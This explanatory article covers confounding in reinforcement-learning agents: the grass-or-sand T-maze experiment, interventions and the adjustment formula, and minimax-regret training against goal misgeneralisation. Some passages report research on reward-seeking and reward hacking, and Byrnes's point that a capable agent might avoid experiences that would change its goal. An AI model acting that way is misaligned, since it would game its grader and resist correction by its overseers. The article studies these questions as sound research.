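# Confounding in reinforcement-learning agents: testing whether reward or another cue drives behaviour

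## What it means to say that reward drives an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which returns a number called the reward signal. A learning algorithm uses this number to make some actions more likely and others less likely. Training produces a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes and remembers. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play board games and video games, and AI companies now use it to train language models.

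A reinforcement-learning agent can collect the reward every time without acting for it, though people tend to explain its behaviour that way. Some other feature of the environment may have accompanied the reward throughout training, and a policy that follows this feature scores just as well as one that follows what the designers intended. Statisticians call this confounding. Only an experiment can separate the two explanations, and to design one, researchers must first decide what "reward drives the agent" means, because the phrase covers at least three different claims.

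### From reward signal to policy

A T-shaped maze illustrates how the training works. The agent starts at the foot of the stem, walks up to the junction and turns left or right. One of the two ends holds a pill. The episode ends when the agent reaches either end, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it finished at the pill and 0 otherwise. The pill is the reward object, the object that yields reward when the agent collects it. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used a maze of this kind in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020) to show how an analyst can find out what a trained agent follows.

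A simple learning rule, Q-learning, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. The entry estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action there. Lecture slides from MIT give the update after each step as

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

where r is the reward just received, s′ the next situation, γ a factor that discounts later reward, and α the size of the step. Suppose that α is 0.1, that every entry starts at zero and that the pill lies to the left. The agent happens to turn left and finds the pill. The episode is over, so the term for later reward drops out, and the entry for "left" rises to 0.1. A second success takes it to 0.19, and after twenty it stands at about 0.88, while the entry for "right" is still zero. An agent that mostly picks the action with the higher entry will now turn left in this situation.

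Policy-gradient methods do not use the table. They adjust the weights of a neural network directly, so that actions followed by more reward become more probable in similar situations. A table has a separate entry for each complete observation, so changing one entry leaves the rest alone. A network uses the same weights for all observations, so one success also changes its output in other mazes, and the features that the network computes determine which ones. If a lamp was burning at the junction when the agent found the pill on the left, the update may strengthen turning left towards pills, turning left at lamps, or some mixture, and the reward of 1 carries no information about which of these led to it.

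In the formula, reward is an input to the learning rule, and the agent's observation need not contain it. Once the developers stop training and freeze the weights, the rule no longer runs, and the policy keeps choosing actions without any reward signal. *Two notions of a goal* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise describes learning from feedback and choosing actions as separable processes in an agent with a training cut-off, with only the choosing continuing after deployment.

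### Three claims in one phrase

"Reward drives the behaviour" can mean that the reward signal shaped the policy during training. This is a claim about the agent's history, so testing it requires a different training history. The experimenter trains a second agent from the same starting weights in the same mazes, rewards it for reaching the end without the pill, and compares the two policies. For an agent that learned its task from reward, the answer is almost certain to be yes. That answer is not very informative, because the reward signal shaped the policy of an agent that follows the lamp just as much as that of an agent that follows the pill.

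Saying that reward drives an agent can also mean that the position of the reward object guides the agent's current choice. To test this, the analyst keeps the policy frozen, moves the pill while leaving the lamp, walls and starting point unchanged, and records whether the agent's turn changes. Retraining would be the wrong experiment because it would produce a different agent.

Someone may instead mean that the agent represents what earns reward and acts on that representation. Moving the pill cannot settle this, because an agent may go to pills simply because training strengthened going to pills. A test has to change the agent's information about what earns reward while leaving the pill and everything else in place. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, do this with language models, altering their beliefs by training them further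 on invented documents. They call a model reward-seeking only if it represents its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) and its beliefs about that grader guide what it does. They add that a model can consistently collect high reward without any internal concept of reward.

Reward can shape an agent during training without making it respond later to information about what pays. An answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) illustrates this with two small networks, both trained by the same reward-based algorithm to choose between an arm that pays 1 and an arm that pays 0. The first network takes no input. It learns to choose the left arm, which pays, and keeps choosing it if someone swaps the payoffs after training has stopped. The second network is recurrent, so it carries memory from one step to the next, and it receives its own reward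 history as input. If it has trained through enough swaps, it will choose the wrong arm a few times after a new swap, perhaps five, and then switch, even though its weights are frozen.

The change of arm after the intervention shows that the agent's behaviour depends on information about reward. It does not show how the agent stores that information, or whether anything in the agent deserves to be called a belief. According to the same answer, a one-line rule could replace the recurrent network: repeat the last action while the rewards keep coming, and reverse it when they stop.

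### Turner's argument and the main reply

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether trained agents come to pursue reward itself. A standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward signal, from which it is easy to conclude that a capable agent will have reward as its goal. Turner (2022) rejects this inference in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward triggers an update and so "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that these grooves depend on what the agent was computing when the reward arrived.

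Turner gives the example of an agent whose trainer presses a button each time the agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press causes an update that strengthens the computations active at that moment, which recognise rubbish and move an arm. Later the agent may work out that the button causes the updates. Turner argues that this knowledge gives it no motive to press the button, because no earlier update strengthened computations for seeking the button.

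Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. Suppose the agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight. Training then favours reaching red objects as much as it favours reaching the goal or obtaining reward. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but only under demanding conditions. The conditions for Q-learning in the MIT slides include visiting every state and action infinitely often. Turner thinks no agent in the real world will explore like that, since trying everything would soon destroy it.

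Turner's argument is limited in two ways. In a note added in 2023, he restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy without giving the agent a separate model of its environment to plan with. He also defines a "reward optimizer" by its behaviour, as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly, so his definition differs from Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking.

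The main reply came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in the discussion under the essay. He argued that if a system understands its world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training by gradient descent should favour the reward-seeking policy. This assumes that reward and task completion differ somewhere in training, which Christiano thinks will happen in practice. The two policies would score equally only if the reward function agreed perfectly with the task, which he calls an extremely strong condition. Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the thread, answered that the early examples matter. While reward and task completion are still closely correlated, an agent may come to pursue either or both, and a capable agent that pursues the task may later avoid experiences that would change its goal. But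 Byrnes would also soften Turner's conclusion from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily".

The disagreement depends on how often and how early in training reward is separated from the cues that usually accompany it. In the maze, the pill and the reward always occur together, so nothing in training favours an agent that pursues reward over one that pursues pills. Christiano's argument is stronger when a human or automated grader makes mistakes, because those mistakes separate reward from its usual cues. The forum answer about the two arms adds that the training method alone settles little, since a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that itself tracks reward.

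In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner gives up one of his old arguments, that an agent early in training could not yet know about reward. Language models learn the concept from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen it from the start. He now thinks the pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. Olli Järviniemi, reviewing *Reward is not the optimization target*, accepted its basic point but judged various forms of reward-seeking very likely. Both judgements seem right. The training method does not imply that reward is an agent's goal, and experiments are needed to find out whether a particular agent pursues it. Observing that the agent succeeds is not enough because, as Turner notes, different motivations can produce identical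 behaviour.

### Confounders, interventions and causal effects

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither causes the other. For example, hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and crime. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) use this example in *Causal Inference in Statistics* to introduce the idea of an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Intervening on ice-cream sales would presumably not affect crime, however closely the two vary together.

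The lamp can play the part of the weather. Suppose that the program which builds the mazes lights the lamp at random in half of them. Where the lamp is on, the program puts the pill on the left, and where it is off, on the right. Write L for the lamp, R for the position of the pill and A for the agent's turn:

```
          L (lamp)
         /        \
        v          v
  R (pill) --?--> A (turn)
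```

An arrow means that one variable helps to determine another. The lamp determines where the pill goes, and it may also sway the agent directly. The question mark stands over the arrow that the analyst wants to know about. Written as equations, the graph is

```
L = on or off, at random
R = left if L is on, otherwise right
A = policy(R, L, chance)
```

The do-operator describes an intervention on such a system. As Déletang and colleagues explain, it replaces one variable's equation with a constant. Under do(R = left), the second line becomes "R = left" and the others stay the same. The lamp is still on in half of the mazes, but it no longer affects where the pill lies. P(A = left | do(R = left)) can therefore differ from P(A = left | R = left), an ordinary conditional probability that describes only the mazes in which the pill was on the left without intervention. The lamp was on in all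 of those mazes.

The causal effect of a variable X on an action is the change in the action's probability when one sets X to different values by intervention:

P(action | do(X = x)) − P(action | do(X = x′))

The pill's effect on the agent's turn is P(A = left | do(R = left)) − P(A = left | do(R = right)). Its value depends on what the agent would do in mazes it has never encountered. The lamp can be on or off and the pill can be on the left or right, which gives four kinds of maze, but the building program produces only two of them. To earn full reward, the agent must turn a particular way in each of those two, but it could turn either way in the others. Four fixed rules therefore earn full reward, and the pill's effect is not the same under all four.

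| Rule | Lamp on, pill right | Lamp off, pill left | Causal effect of the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the pill | right | left | 1 |
| Turn left if the lamp is on, otherwise right | left | right | 0 |
| Turn left only if the lamp is on and the pill is left | right | right | 0.5 |
| Turn left if the lamp is on or the pill is left | left | left | 0.5 |

In the mazes that the program builds, the observed difference P(A = left | R = left) − P(A = left | R = right) equals 1 for every row. The last two rules also have the same causal effect and differ only in their turns in the two new kinds of maze, so it is useful to look at the separate combinations as well as the average. The analyst must intervene on the lamp separately, after the program has placed the pill, because switching the lamp earlier would move the pill too.

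Causal questions fall into three layers, which Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) call seeing, doing and imagining in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. Seeing concerns which things occur together, doing concerns what happens under an intervention, and imagining concerns what would have happened if things had gone differently. The effect of the pill is a question about doing. Observational data can sometimes answer it, but only when combined with assumptions about the graph. Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that such assumptions underlie all causal inference.

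Drawing the causal arrows is easier for an analyst of artificial agents than for an epidemiologist, who has to guess at many of them. Anyone who has the code of a simulated maze knows what places the pill and what lights the lamp, so only the arrows into the agent's action are in doubt. The simulator described by Déletang and colleagues can also rewind a rollout (one recorded run of the agent), change a single thing and let the run continue from there.

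### Correlation in training and correlation in testing

During training, the link between lamp and pill lets the agent learn to respond to the lamp. All four rules in the table earn the same reward, so the reward signal doesn't favour the one the designers wanted. Which rule the agent learns depends on factors such as how easily the network detects the lamp compared with the pill. Højmark and colleagues cite two well-known cases. A game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and a medical classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of pneumonia.

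If the test mazes come from the same program as the training mazes, the link is still present and the test cannot show which rule the agent learned. An agent that follows the lamp and an agent that follows the pill both get perfect scores. Running more episodes does not help, because it only measures the success rate more precisely, and that rate is the same for all four rules.

Confounded training and confounded testing are separate faults, and fixing one does not fix the other. Suppose a developer trains an agent in all four kinds of maze, so that only the pill predicts reward, but tests it only in the two old kinds. The agent has probably learned to follow the pill, but the test gives no evidence of this. If a developer instead trains an agent in the two old kinds and tests it in all four, the test will reveal whether it follows the lamp, but an agent that does will keep doing so until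 it is retrained on better mazes. Déletang and colleagues compared agents trained in each way and found them almost indistinguishable until the experimenters moved the pill.

### The analyst's problem and the learner's

Causal reinforcement learning, the field that Bareinboim and colleagues survey, mainly addresses a different problem: how a learner can find a good policy, often from data produced by someone else's decisions. For example, a program might learn to prescribe from hospital records in which doctors gave the stronger drug to patients who looked worse, but nobody recorded how the patients looked. In these records the stronger drug is associated with poorer recovery, so a naive learner will avoid it. The confounder is the patient's unrecorded condition, which affects both the treatment and the outcome.

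This learner needs P(outcome | do(action)), the effect of an action on the world. The analyst of a finished agent can use the same graphs and do-operator, but needs P(action | do(feature)), the effect of some feature of the world on the action, so the action is now the effect rather than the cause. The learner often cannot experiment, because only past records are available or because trying drugs on patients would be wrong. The analyst usually can, because they have the agent and a simulator and can put the pill wherever the test requires.

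A remedy for one problem may therefore do nothing for the other. When a learner acts for itself and observes the results, which Bareinboim and colleagues call online learning, no unseen doctor influences its data, so it can correctly estimate the effect of each action. The agent in the maze learns this way. It tries both turns in mazes where the lamp and the pill always agree, and accurately estimates the reward for each turn there. It may still follow the lamp after training.

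## Worked example: a maze whose floor gives away the reward

In Déletang and colleagues' T-shaped maze experiment, the floor has the same role as the lamp. The corridors are covered in grass or sand, and while one of their agents was in training, the type of floor always indicated which end held the pill. The researchers then changed the floor and the pill's location separately, which showed them whether that agent was going to the pill or following the floor.

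### The maze and the two agents

The maze is a small grid seen from above. In the code released with the paper, Google DeepMind's *agent_debugger*, the agent starts at the foot of the stem. Its shortest route to the pill takes five moves, three to the junction and two more to one of the ends. The agent observes the whole grid at every step, so it can use the pill, the floor or both from the first move without needing to remember either.

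The program that builds the mazes picks a grass or sand floor with equal probability. It then places the pill using a setting named `corr`, the probability that the pill goes to the usual end for that floor (left for grass, right for sand). With `corr` at 1, the pill is always on the left in grass mazes and on the right in sand mazes. With `corr` at 0.5, all four combinations of floor and pill position are equally likely.

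Agent A trained in the two matched kinds of maze, where following the floor earns as much as following the pill. Agent B trained in all four kinds, where following the floor earns only half as much on average. Déletang and colleagues assume that the analyst testing the agents shares no information with the people who trained them, so the analyst knows only that both agents fetch the pill.

### Replaying and branching a run

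To rewind a run and change one thing in it, the simulator must be able to repeat the run exactly. Déletang and colleagues describe the agent and the maze as two systems that exchange signals. At step t the world is in state w_t and produces an observation o_t. The agent updates its memory m_t and picks an action a_t, which helps to determine the next state of the world. Chance can enter at every one of these points, so the simulator gathers all of it into a single random seed, ω. Everything else is then a fixed function of what came before:

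```
w_t = W(w_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, ω)     state of the world
o_t = O(w_t, ω)                  observation
m_t = M(m_{t−1}, o_t, ω)         memory
a_t = A(m_t, ω)                  action
```

The seed and the starting state together determine the run, so repeating both reproduces it exactly, while changing the seed gives a new run. If the analyst keeps the seed but changes the state at one step, the simulator produces a branch that matches the original run up to that step, and any later difference comes from the change.

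The released code stores each step of a run as a record containing the agent's memory, the state of the game and the latest observation. To move the pill, the code copies the record, changes the pill's position in the copy and redraws the grid. Without the redrawing, the agent would choose its first move after the intervention from an observation that showed the pill in its old position.

The paper also recommends an order of work. The analyst first puts the agent in test environments and tries out interventions to learn which variables matter. Then they write down a causal model of those variables and the arrows between them, and use rollouts to estimate any unknown probabilities. Finally, they use the model to answer a question, such as how likely the agent is to go left under do(R = left), and check the answer in the simulator.

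Déletang and colleagues use a flat prior for the estimates. When there are two possible outcomes, this amounts to adding one imaginary case of each to the data. If an agent goes left in k of n rollouts, its estimated probability of going left is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

### The graph and the random switches

The model of the maze has four variables. F is the floor, R is the position of the pill (the reward object), T is the end the agent chooses, and C is whatever makes the floor match the pill's position.

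```
           C (unobserved)
          /              \
         v                v
    F (floor)          R (pill)
         \                /
          ?              ?
           \            /
            v          v
          T (end chosen)
```

The confounder, C, is the program's random choice between a grass world and a sand world, which determines both the floor tiles and the pill's location. The analyst does not observe C, though it is easy to find in the released code. In the maze with the lamp, the lamp itself determined where the pill went, but here no arrow runs from floor to pill, so changing the floor does not move the pill.

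The experimenters begin each trial by choosing one of the two matched mazes at random. They put the agent at the start and decide at random whether to move the pill to the other end. They then leave the agent alone until the episode finishes and record which end it reached. To test the floor, they leave the pill in place and decide at random whether to switch the floor type.

The random decision to switch cuts the arrow from C to R. A pill on the left previously came with grass, but now it is equally likely to come with grass or sand, so an agent that only follows the floor will reach the pill about half the time.

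### What the 1,000 rollouts showed

Déletang and colleagues estimated six probabilities for each agent from 1,000 rollouts. The first two rows of the table are for mazes without intervention, and the others are for mazes where the experimenters set the pill or the floor.

| Condition | End chosen | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = left, no intervention | left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| R = right, no intervention | right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
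| do(R = left) | left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| do(R = right) | right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| do(F = grass) | left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| do(F = sand) | right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

The maze has only two ends, so the probability of going left is 1 minus the probability of going right. For agent A, P(T = left | do(R = right)) is 1 − 0.473 = 0.527. The causal effects on going left are then:

```
                      Agent A                   Agent B
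Moving the pill       0.536 − 0.527 = 0.009     0.996 − 0.004 = 0.992
Changing the floor    0.996 − 0.013 = 0.983     0.515 − 0.503 = 0.012
```

Agent A follows the floor and agent B follows the pill. The effects of 0.009 and 0.012 are small enough to be due to chance. Without interventions, the observed difference P(T = left | R = left) − P(T = left | R = right) is 0.983 for agent A and 0.992 for agent B. Interpreting this difference as the effect of the pill would be almost exactly right for agent B but completely wrong for agent A.

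A figure near 0.5 in this table does not mean that the agent was undecided. Each interventional probability is an average over the variable that the experimenters did not set, so an agent that follows the floor with complete consistency scores about 0.5 when they set the pill. The separate combinations make this clearer. Agent A goes left with probability 0.996 in grass mazes with the pill on the left, and its average over all grass mazes is also 0.996, so it must go left about as often when the pill is on the right. The same reasoning fills in the rest:

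| Maze | Agent A goes left | Agent B goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, pill left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Grass, pill right | about 0.996 | about 0.004 |
| Sand, pill left | about 0.013 | about 0.996 |
| Sand, pill right | 0.013 | 0.004 |

Agent A's 0.536 is a weighted average of 0.996 on grass and 0.013 on sand. It would be slightly above one half if slightly more than half of the mazes happened to have grass. The recurring 0.996 is probably a perfect score. Random switching divides 1,000 rollouts into four groups of about 250, and with a flat prior, an agent that went left in all 250 rollouts of a group would get 251/252, or 0.996.

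The paper attributes agent A's behaviour to biased training mazes and to the floor being more salient than the pill. This is plausible, since the floor covers six cells in the released maze and the pill covers one, but the experiment did not vary salience. It also compared only two trained agents, and another network trained in agent A's mazes from different starting weights might have learned to follow the pill.

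The original paper is inconsistent about the floors. Its description of the set-up pairs sand with left and grass with right. An agent trained on that pairing and guided by the floor would go right on grass, but the table shows agent A going left on grass almost every time. The code released by Google DeepMind matches the table. Its maze builder puts the pill at the north end for sand and at the south end for grass, and the notebook that reproduces the experiment labels the north end "right". The agent walks east towards the junction, so north is on its left, which may explain the wording in the paper. The mix-up does not change the size of any effect.

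### The adjustment formula

To get from rollouts to P(T = left | do(R = left)), the paper uses the adjustment formula, a standard result in causal inference. It follows from the graph in three steps. According to the graph, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

```
P(c, f, r, t) = P(c) P(f | c) P(r | c) P(t | f, r)
```

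An intervention that puts the pill on the left removes the factor P(r | c), because C no longer determines the pill's position, and sets r to "left" everywhere else:

```
P(c, f, t | do(R = left)) = P(c) P(f | c) P(t | f, R = left)
```

The unobserved C now appears only in the first two factors. Summing over its values turns them into P(f), the overall frequency of each floor, so the analyst never needs to know what C is. Summing over the floors as well gives the formula:

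```
P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f)
```

Ordinary conditioning gives almost the same expression:

```
P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f | R = left)
```

The two formulas differ only in the last factor. Conditioning weights each floor by how often it occurs when the pill is on the left, while adjustment weights it by how often it occurs overall. The formula for the floor's effect is the same, with F and R swapped.

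Conditioning and adjustment can weight the floors very differently. Suppose an analyst switches the pill in only one maze in five, and the agent follows the floor perfectly. Of the mazes with the pill on the left, 80% then have grass. Conditioning gives a probability of going left of 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8 when the pill is on the left, and 0.2 when it is on the right. The pill appears to have an effect of 0.6, although the agent ignores it. Adjustment weights each floor by one half, which gives a probability of 0.5 for both pill positions and therefore an effect of zero.

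If the analyst switches the pill's side in a random half of the mazes, floor and pill become independent in the new data. P(F | R) then equals P(F), and the two formulas agree except for chance imbalances in the sample. Google DeepMind's notebook doesn't use the formula. It runs the agent twice in each of 100 starting mazes, once with the pill set to the right and once with it set to the left, and counts where the agent ends up.

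Randomising the pill's position also protects against confounders that the formula omits, including ones the analyst has not thought of. The derivation assumes that C influences the agent's choice only through the floor and the pill. If the walls also changed colour with C and the agent followed the walls, an analyst who applied the formula to unswitched mazes and adjusted only for the floor could mistake the walls' effect for the pill's. Randomisation prevents this because it makes the pill's position unrelated to the walls or any other feature already in the maze.

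### Two empty cells

The adjustment formula needs a value of P(T = left | F = f, R = left) for every floor that occurs. Before the experimenters switch anything, one of those values does not exist. A thousand rollouts from the unaltered program would divide roughly like this:

| | Pill left | Pill right |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 500 | 0 |
| Sand | 0 | 500 |

To estimate the probability that the agent goes left on sand when the pill is on the left, we would divide the number of such rollouts that ended on the left by the total number of such rollouts. Both numbers are zero because floor and pill position are perfectly correlated and this combination never occurs, so the estimate is undefined. Separating the effects of reward and cue requires every combination of the two to occur in the data, a condition statisticians call positivity.

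A little algebra shows how much is missing. Take an agent that always finds the pill in the two matched mazes, and suppose that grass and sand are equally common. Let q be the probability that it goes left on sand with the pill on the left, and u the probability that it goes left on grass with the pill on the right. Then

```
P(T = left | do(R = left))  = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × q
P(T = left | do(R = right)) = 0.5 × u + 0.5 × 0
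effect of the pill          = 0.5 × (1 + q − u)
```

The unswitched data don't restrict q or u, so the effect could be anything from 0 (q = 0, u = 1), which is close to agent A, to 1 (q = 1, u = 0), which is close to agent B. As in the maze with the lamp, more unswitched rollouts would not narrow that range. A different formula would not help either, because it would return the same answer for an agent that follows the pill, where the true effect is 1, and an agent that follows the floor, where it is 0.

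Software can hide this problem if it uses a flat prior, which gives a cell with no rollouts the estimate (0 + 1)/(0 + 2) = 0.5 instead of an error message. If q and u are both 0.5, the pill's and the floor's effects both come out as 0.5. An analyst could then report that the agent gives equal weight to pill and floor when both numbers came from the prior. Printing the number of rollouts in each cell before any effect helps prevent this mistake.

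The gap has to be filled with new data. Déletang and colleagues deal with the same difficulty in their workflow, though they do not use the word positivity. When an intervention forces the system into a state it would never reach by itself, they start fresh rollouts from that state and estimate its probabilities separately, because the existing rollouts never visit it. An analyst who controls the program that builds the mazes can instead lower `corr`. At 0.9, one maze in ten breaks the pattern, so all four cells eventually contain data and the adjustment formula works without any switching, provided the analyst records the floor and no further cue is at work. The rare cells would fill slowly, so their estimates would be less precise.

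New rollouts help only if the intervention changed what the analyst meant to change and nothing else. This is easy to get wrong even in a maze this small. The notebook's function for changing the floor replaces five tiles, but agent A's maze has six, so the tile at the end without the pill keeps the old floor. In agent B's maze, the empty end normally has a special tile that marks the end of the episode. After the notebook moves the pill, the newly empty end has ordinary floor instead, which agent B would not have seen at an empty end in mazes from this builder.

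The notebook also differs from the paper in when an episode finishes. In the paper, reaching either end of the maze finishes it. In the version of the maze that the notebook loads for agent A, only reaching the end with the pill does, so an agent that walks to the empty end can turn round and carry on until the run is cut off after 14 moves. The notebook then records the agent's final position, which may not be the end it chose first, and counts an agent still in the stem as having gone left. The published figures may come from different code, but these details could explain why someone who reruns the experiment gets slightly different numbers for agent A. A simple precaution is to generate each of the four combinations directly with the maze builder and compare those grids, tile by tile, with the altered ones.

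### Finding the cue is harder than finding the fault

Moving the pill was enough to show that something was wrong with agent A. The effect of 0.009 would have come out the same if the analyst had never noticed the floor, because the test involves only the pill and the agent's choice. Déletang and colleagues warn that the next step, identifying the confounding factor once the problem has come to light, can be much harder. (They give the floor type as their example of such a factor. In the graph the confounder is C, and the floor is the cue that connects it to the agent.)

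Agent A reaches the pill almost every time in the unaltered mazes, so whatever it follows must vary with the pill there. That excludes a fixed habit of turning left, for example. Adding the pill's effect to the floor's also tests whether an important cue is missing. If only the floor and the pill guide an agent's choice, the agent always succeeds in the matched mazes, and both floors are equally common, then the pill's effect is 0.5 × (1 + q − u) and the floor's is 0.5 × (1 + u − q), which add up to 1. The sums are 0.992 for agent A and 1.004 for agent B, so there is no sign of a third cue. If agent A had been following the colour of the walls, both effects would have been close to zero.

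If the sum were far below 1, the analyst would know that a cue was missing, but not which one. Here the floor was the only other feature that differed between the two kinds of training maze, so the analyst had only one candidate to test. An environment with patterned walls, moving objects and a clock has many more candidates, and the analyst can randomise only the ones they have thought of.

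## Deciding which cues to suspect

Analysts usually cannot test every feature of an environment, so they need to work out which ones an agent is likely to follow. The best place to start is the agent's training environments. Following a feature could have earned the agent reward there only if that feature was correlated with the reward object.

### Auditing the training environments

For each feature the agent could observe, the analyst supposes that the agent used that feature alone and works out how often it would have reached the reward object. In the maze with the pill, the answers depend on `corr`, the probability that the pill lies at the usual end for the floor:

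| Rule | `corr` = 1 | `corr` = 0.9 | `corr` = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the pill | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go left on grass, right on sand | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Always go left | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When `corr` is 1, following the floor never fails in training, so the floor is the first cue to suspect. When `corr` is 0.9, following it fails in one training maze in ten. Always going left fails half the time at every setting, so that habit is the last to suspect.

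A precise version of this audit comes from Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call each possible arrangement of the environment a level, written θ. V^R(π; θ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in level θ when the function R defines the reward, with later reward discounted. R stands for the true goal, such as reaching a piece of cheese, and R̃ for a proxy goal, such as reaching the top left corner of the maze, where the cheese usually lies. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

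```
argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ)  ⊆  argmax_π V^R(π; θ)
```

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. Only training in distinguishing levels can penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly.

Under this definition, an audit should count only the levels in which following the cue would have made the agent miss reward. There may be fewer of these than levels in which the cue and the reward object were apart. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner but walls cut it off from the mouse, no policy can earn reward. The agent learns nothing from the maze, so it isn't a counterexample to "go to the corner". About 7% of mazes are unsolvable in this way in the generator that places the cheese at random.

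The steps an agent must take to reach reward can become proxies for it, just as nearby places and objects can, so they belong on the list too. In another of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' environments, a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests yield reward. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, a mouse that collects keys for their own sake does almost as well as one that pursues chests. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, the same mouse wastes time collecting keys it cannot use.

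Features that never changed during training also deserve suspicion. In *DSAP*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe a robot that learns to lift a cube and fails when the object has a different shape. Their causal graph treats shape as an unobserved confounder that affects both the state of the scene and the goal. If every training object was a cube, an audit of the training data cannot show how much the policy depends on that shape, because the data contain no other shapes for comparison.

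### Why a few counterexamples may not be enough

Christiano's reply to Turner relied on reward sometimes occurring separately from its usual cues during training. How often this happens also matters. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the return to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is still optimal in the non-distinguishing levels. In the distinguishing levels it earns at least 0, while the best policy earns at most 1. Its average return is therefore at most α below the best. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, giving up the proxy can raise the agent's average return by no more than 0.01.

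Training has limited time and data, so it rarely finds the exact optimum. Suppose that it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Let Λ_train and Λ_deploy be the distributions of levels in training and after it, and let β be the share of C-distinguishing levels in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies

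```
V^R(π; Λ_train)   ≥  max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_train)  − ε
V^R(π; Λ_deploy)  <  max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC
```

With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.8, such a policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.8 afterwards. The theorem establishes only that this policy would look like a good result of training. Whether training produces it depends on the network and the learning algorithm, which the theorem does not model.

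The same paper proposes training against the agent's worst levels. Regret is the gap between the best return possible in a level and the return that the policy gets:

```
G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)
```

In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the distribution of levels to maximize the agent's expected regret, and the agent learns to minimize that maximum. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels, however rare they were originally.

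Theorem 2 says that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then for any distribution Λ_deploy over the same set of levels,

```
V^R(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε
```

This bound does not depend on the share α. The proof relies on the policy being able to observe which level it is in. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has an expected regret of at most ε on every distribution, including the deployment distribution.

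The guarantee holds only if the adversary can reach the distinguishing levels and the reward is correct there, both of which an analyst can check. If the agent cannot observe everything relevant about the level, the bound gains an extra term, which may be large.

### How rare is too rare

To find out how rare distinguishing levels must be for agents to learn the proxy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three gridworlds: one with cheese usually in the corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training, α, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested each agent on 256 levels from a generator of mostly distinguishing levels. Agents trained with domain randomisation, the standard method of drawing levels from a fixed mixture, pursued the proxy when distinguishing levels made up less than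 about 10% of training levels in the corner and keys environments, and less than about 1% in the dish environment.

These agents still earned high returns in the familiar kind of level, and in the new ones they went competently to the corner or the dish. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for in training.

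Training against high-regret levels usually lowered the threshold. In the corner environment, every such method was robust when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version edited its stored levels to create similar ones and calculated regret exactly by solving each maze. It was robust in all three environments at every positive share the researchers tried. Outside small gridworlds, though, developers can rarely calculate the best possible return. When the same method had to estimate that return from the agent's past successes, it did worse than domain randomisation in the keys environment. An agent seldom earns a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate for those levels was too low.

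Longer training helped domain randomisation a little. In the dish environment, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, it gradually stopped producing agents that went for the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not make domain randomisation as robust as most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

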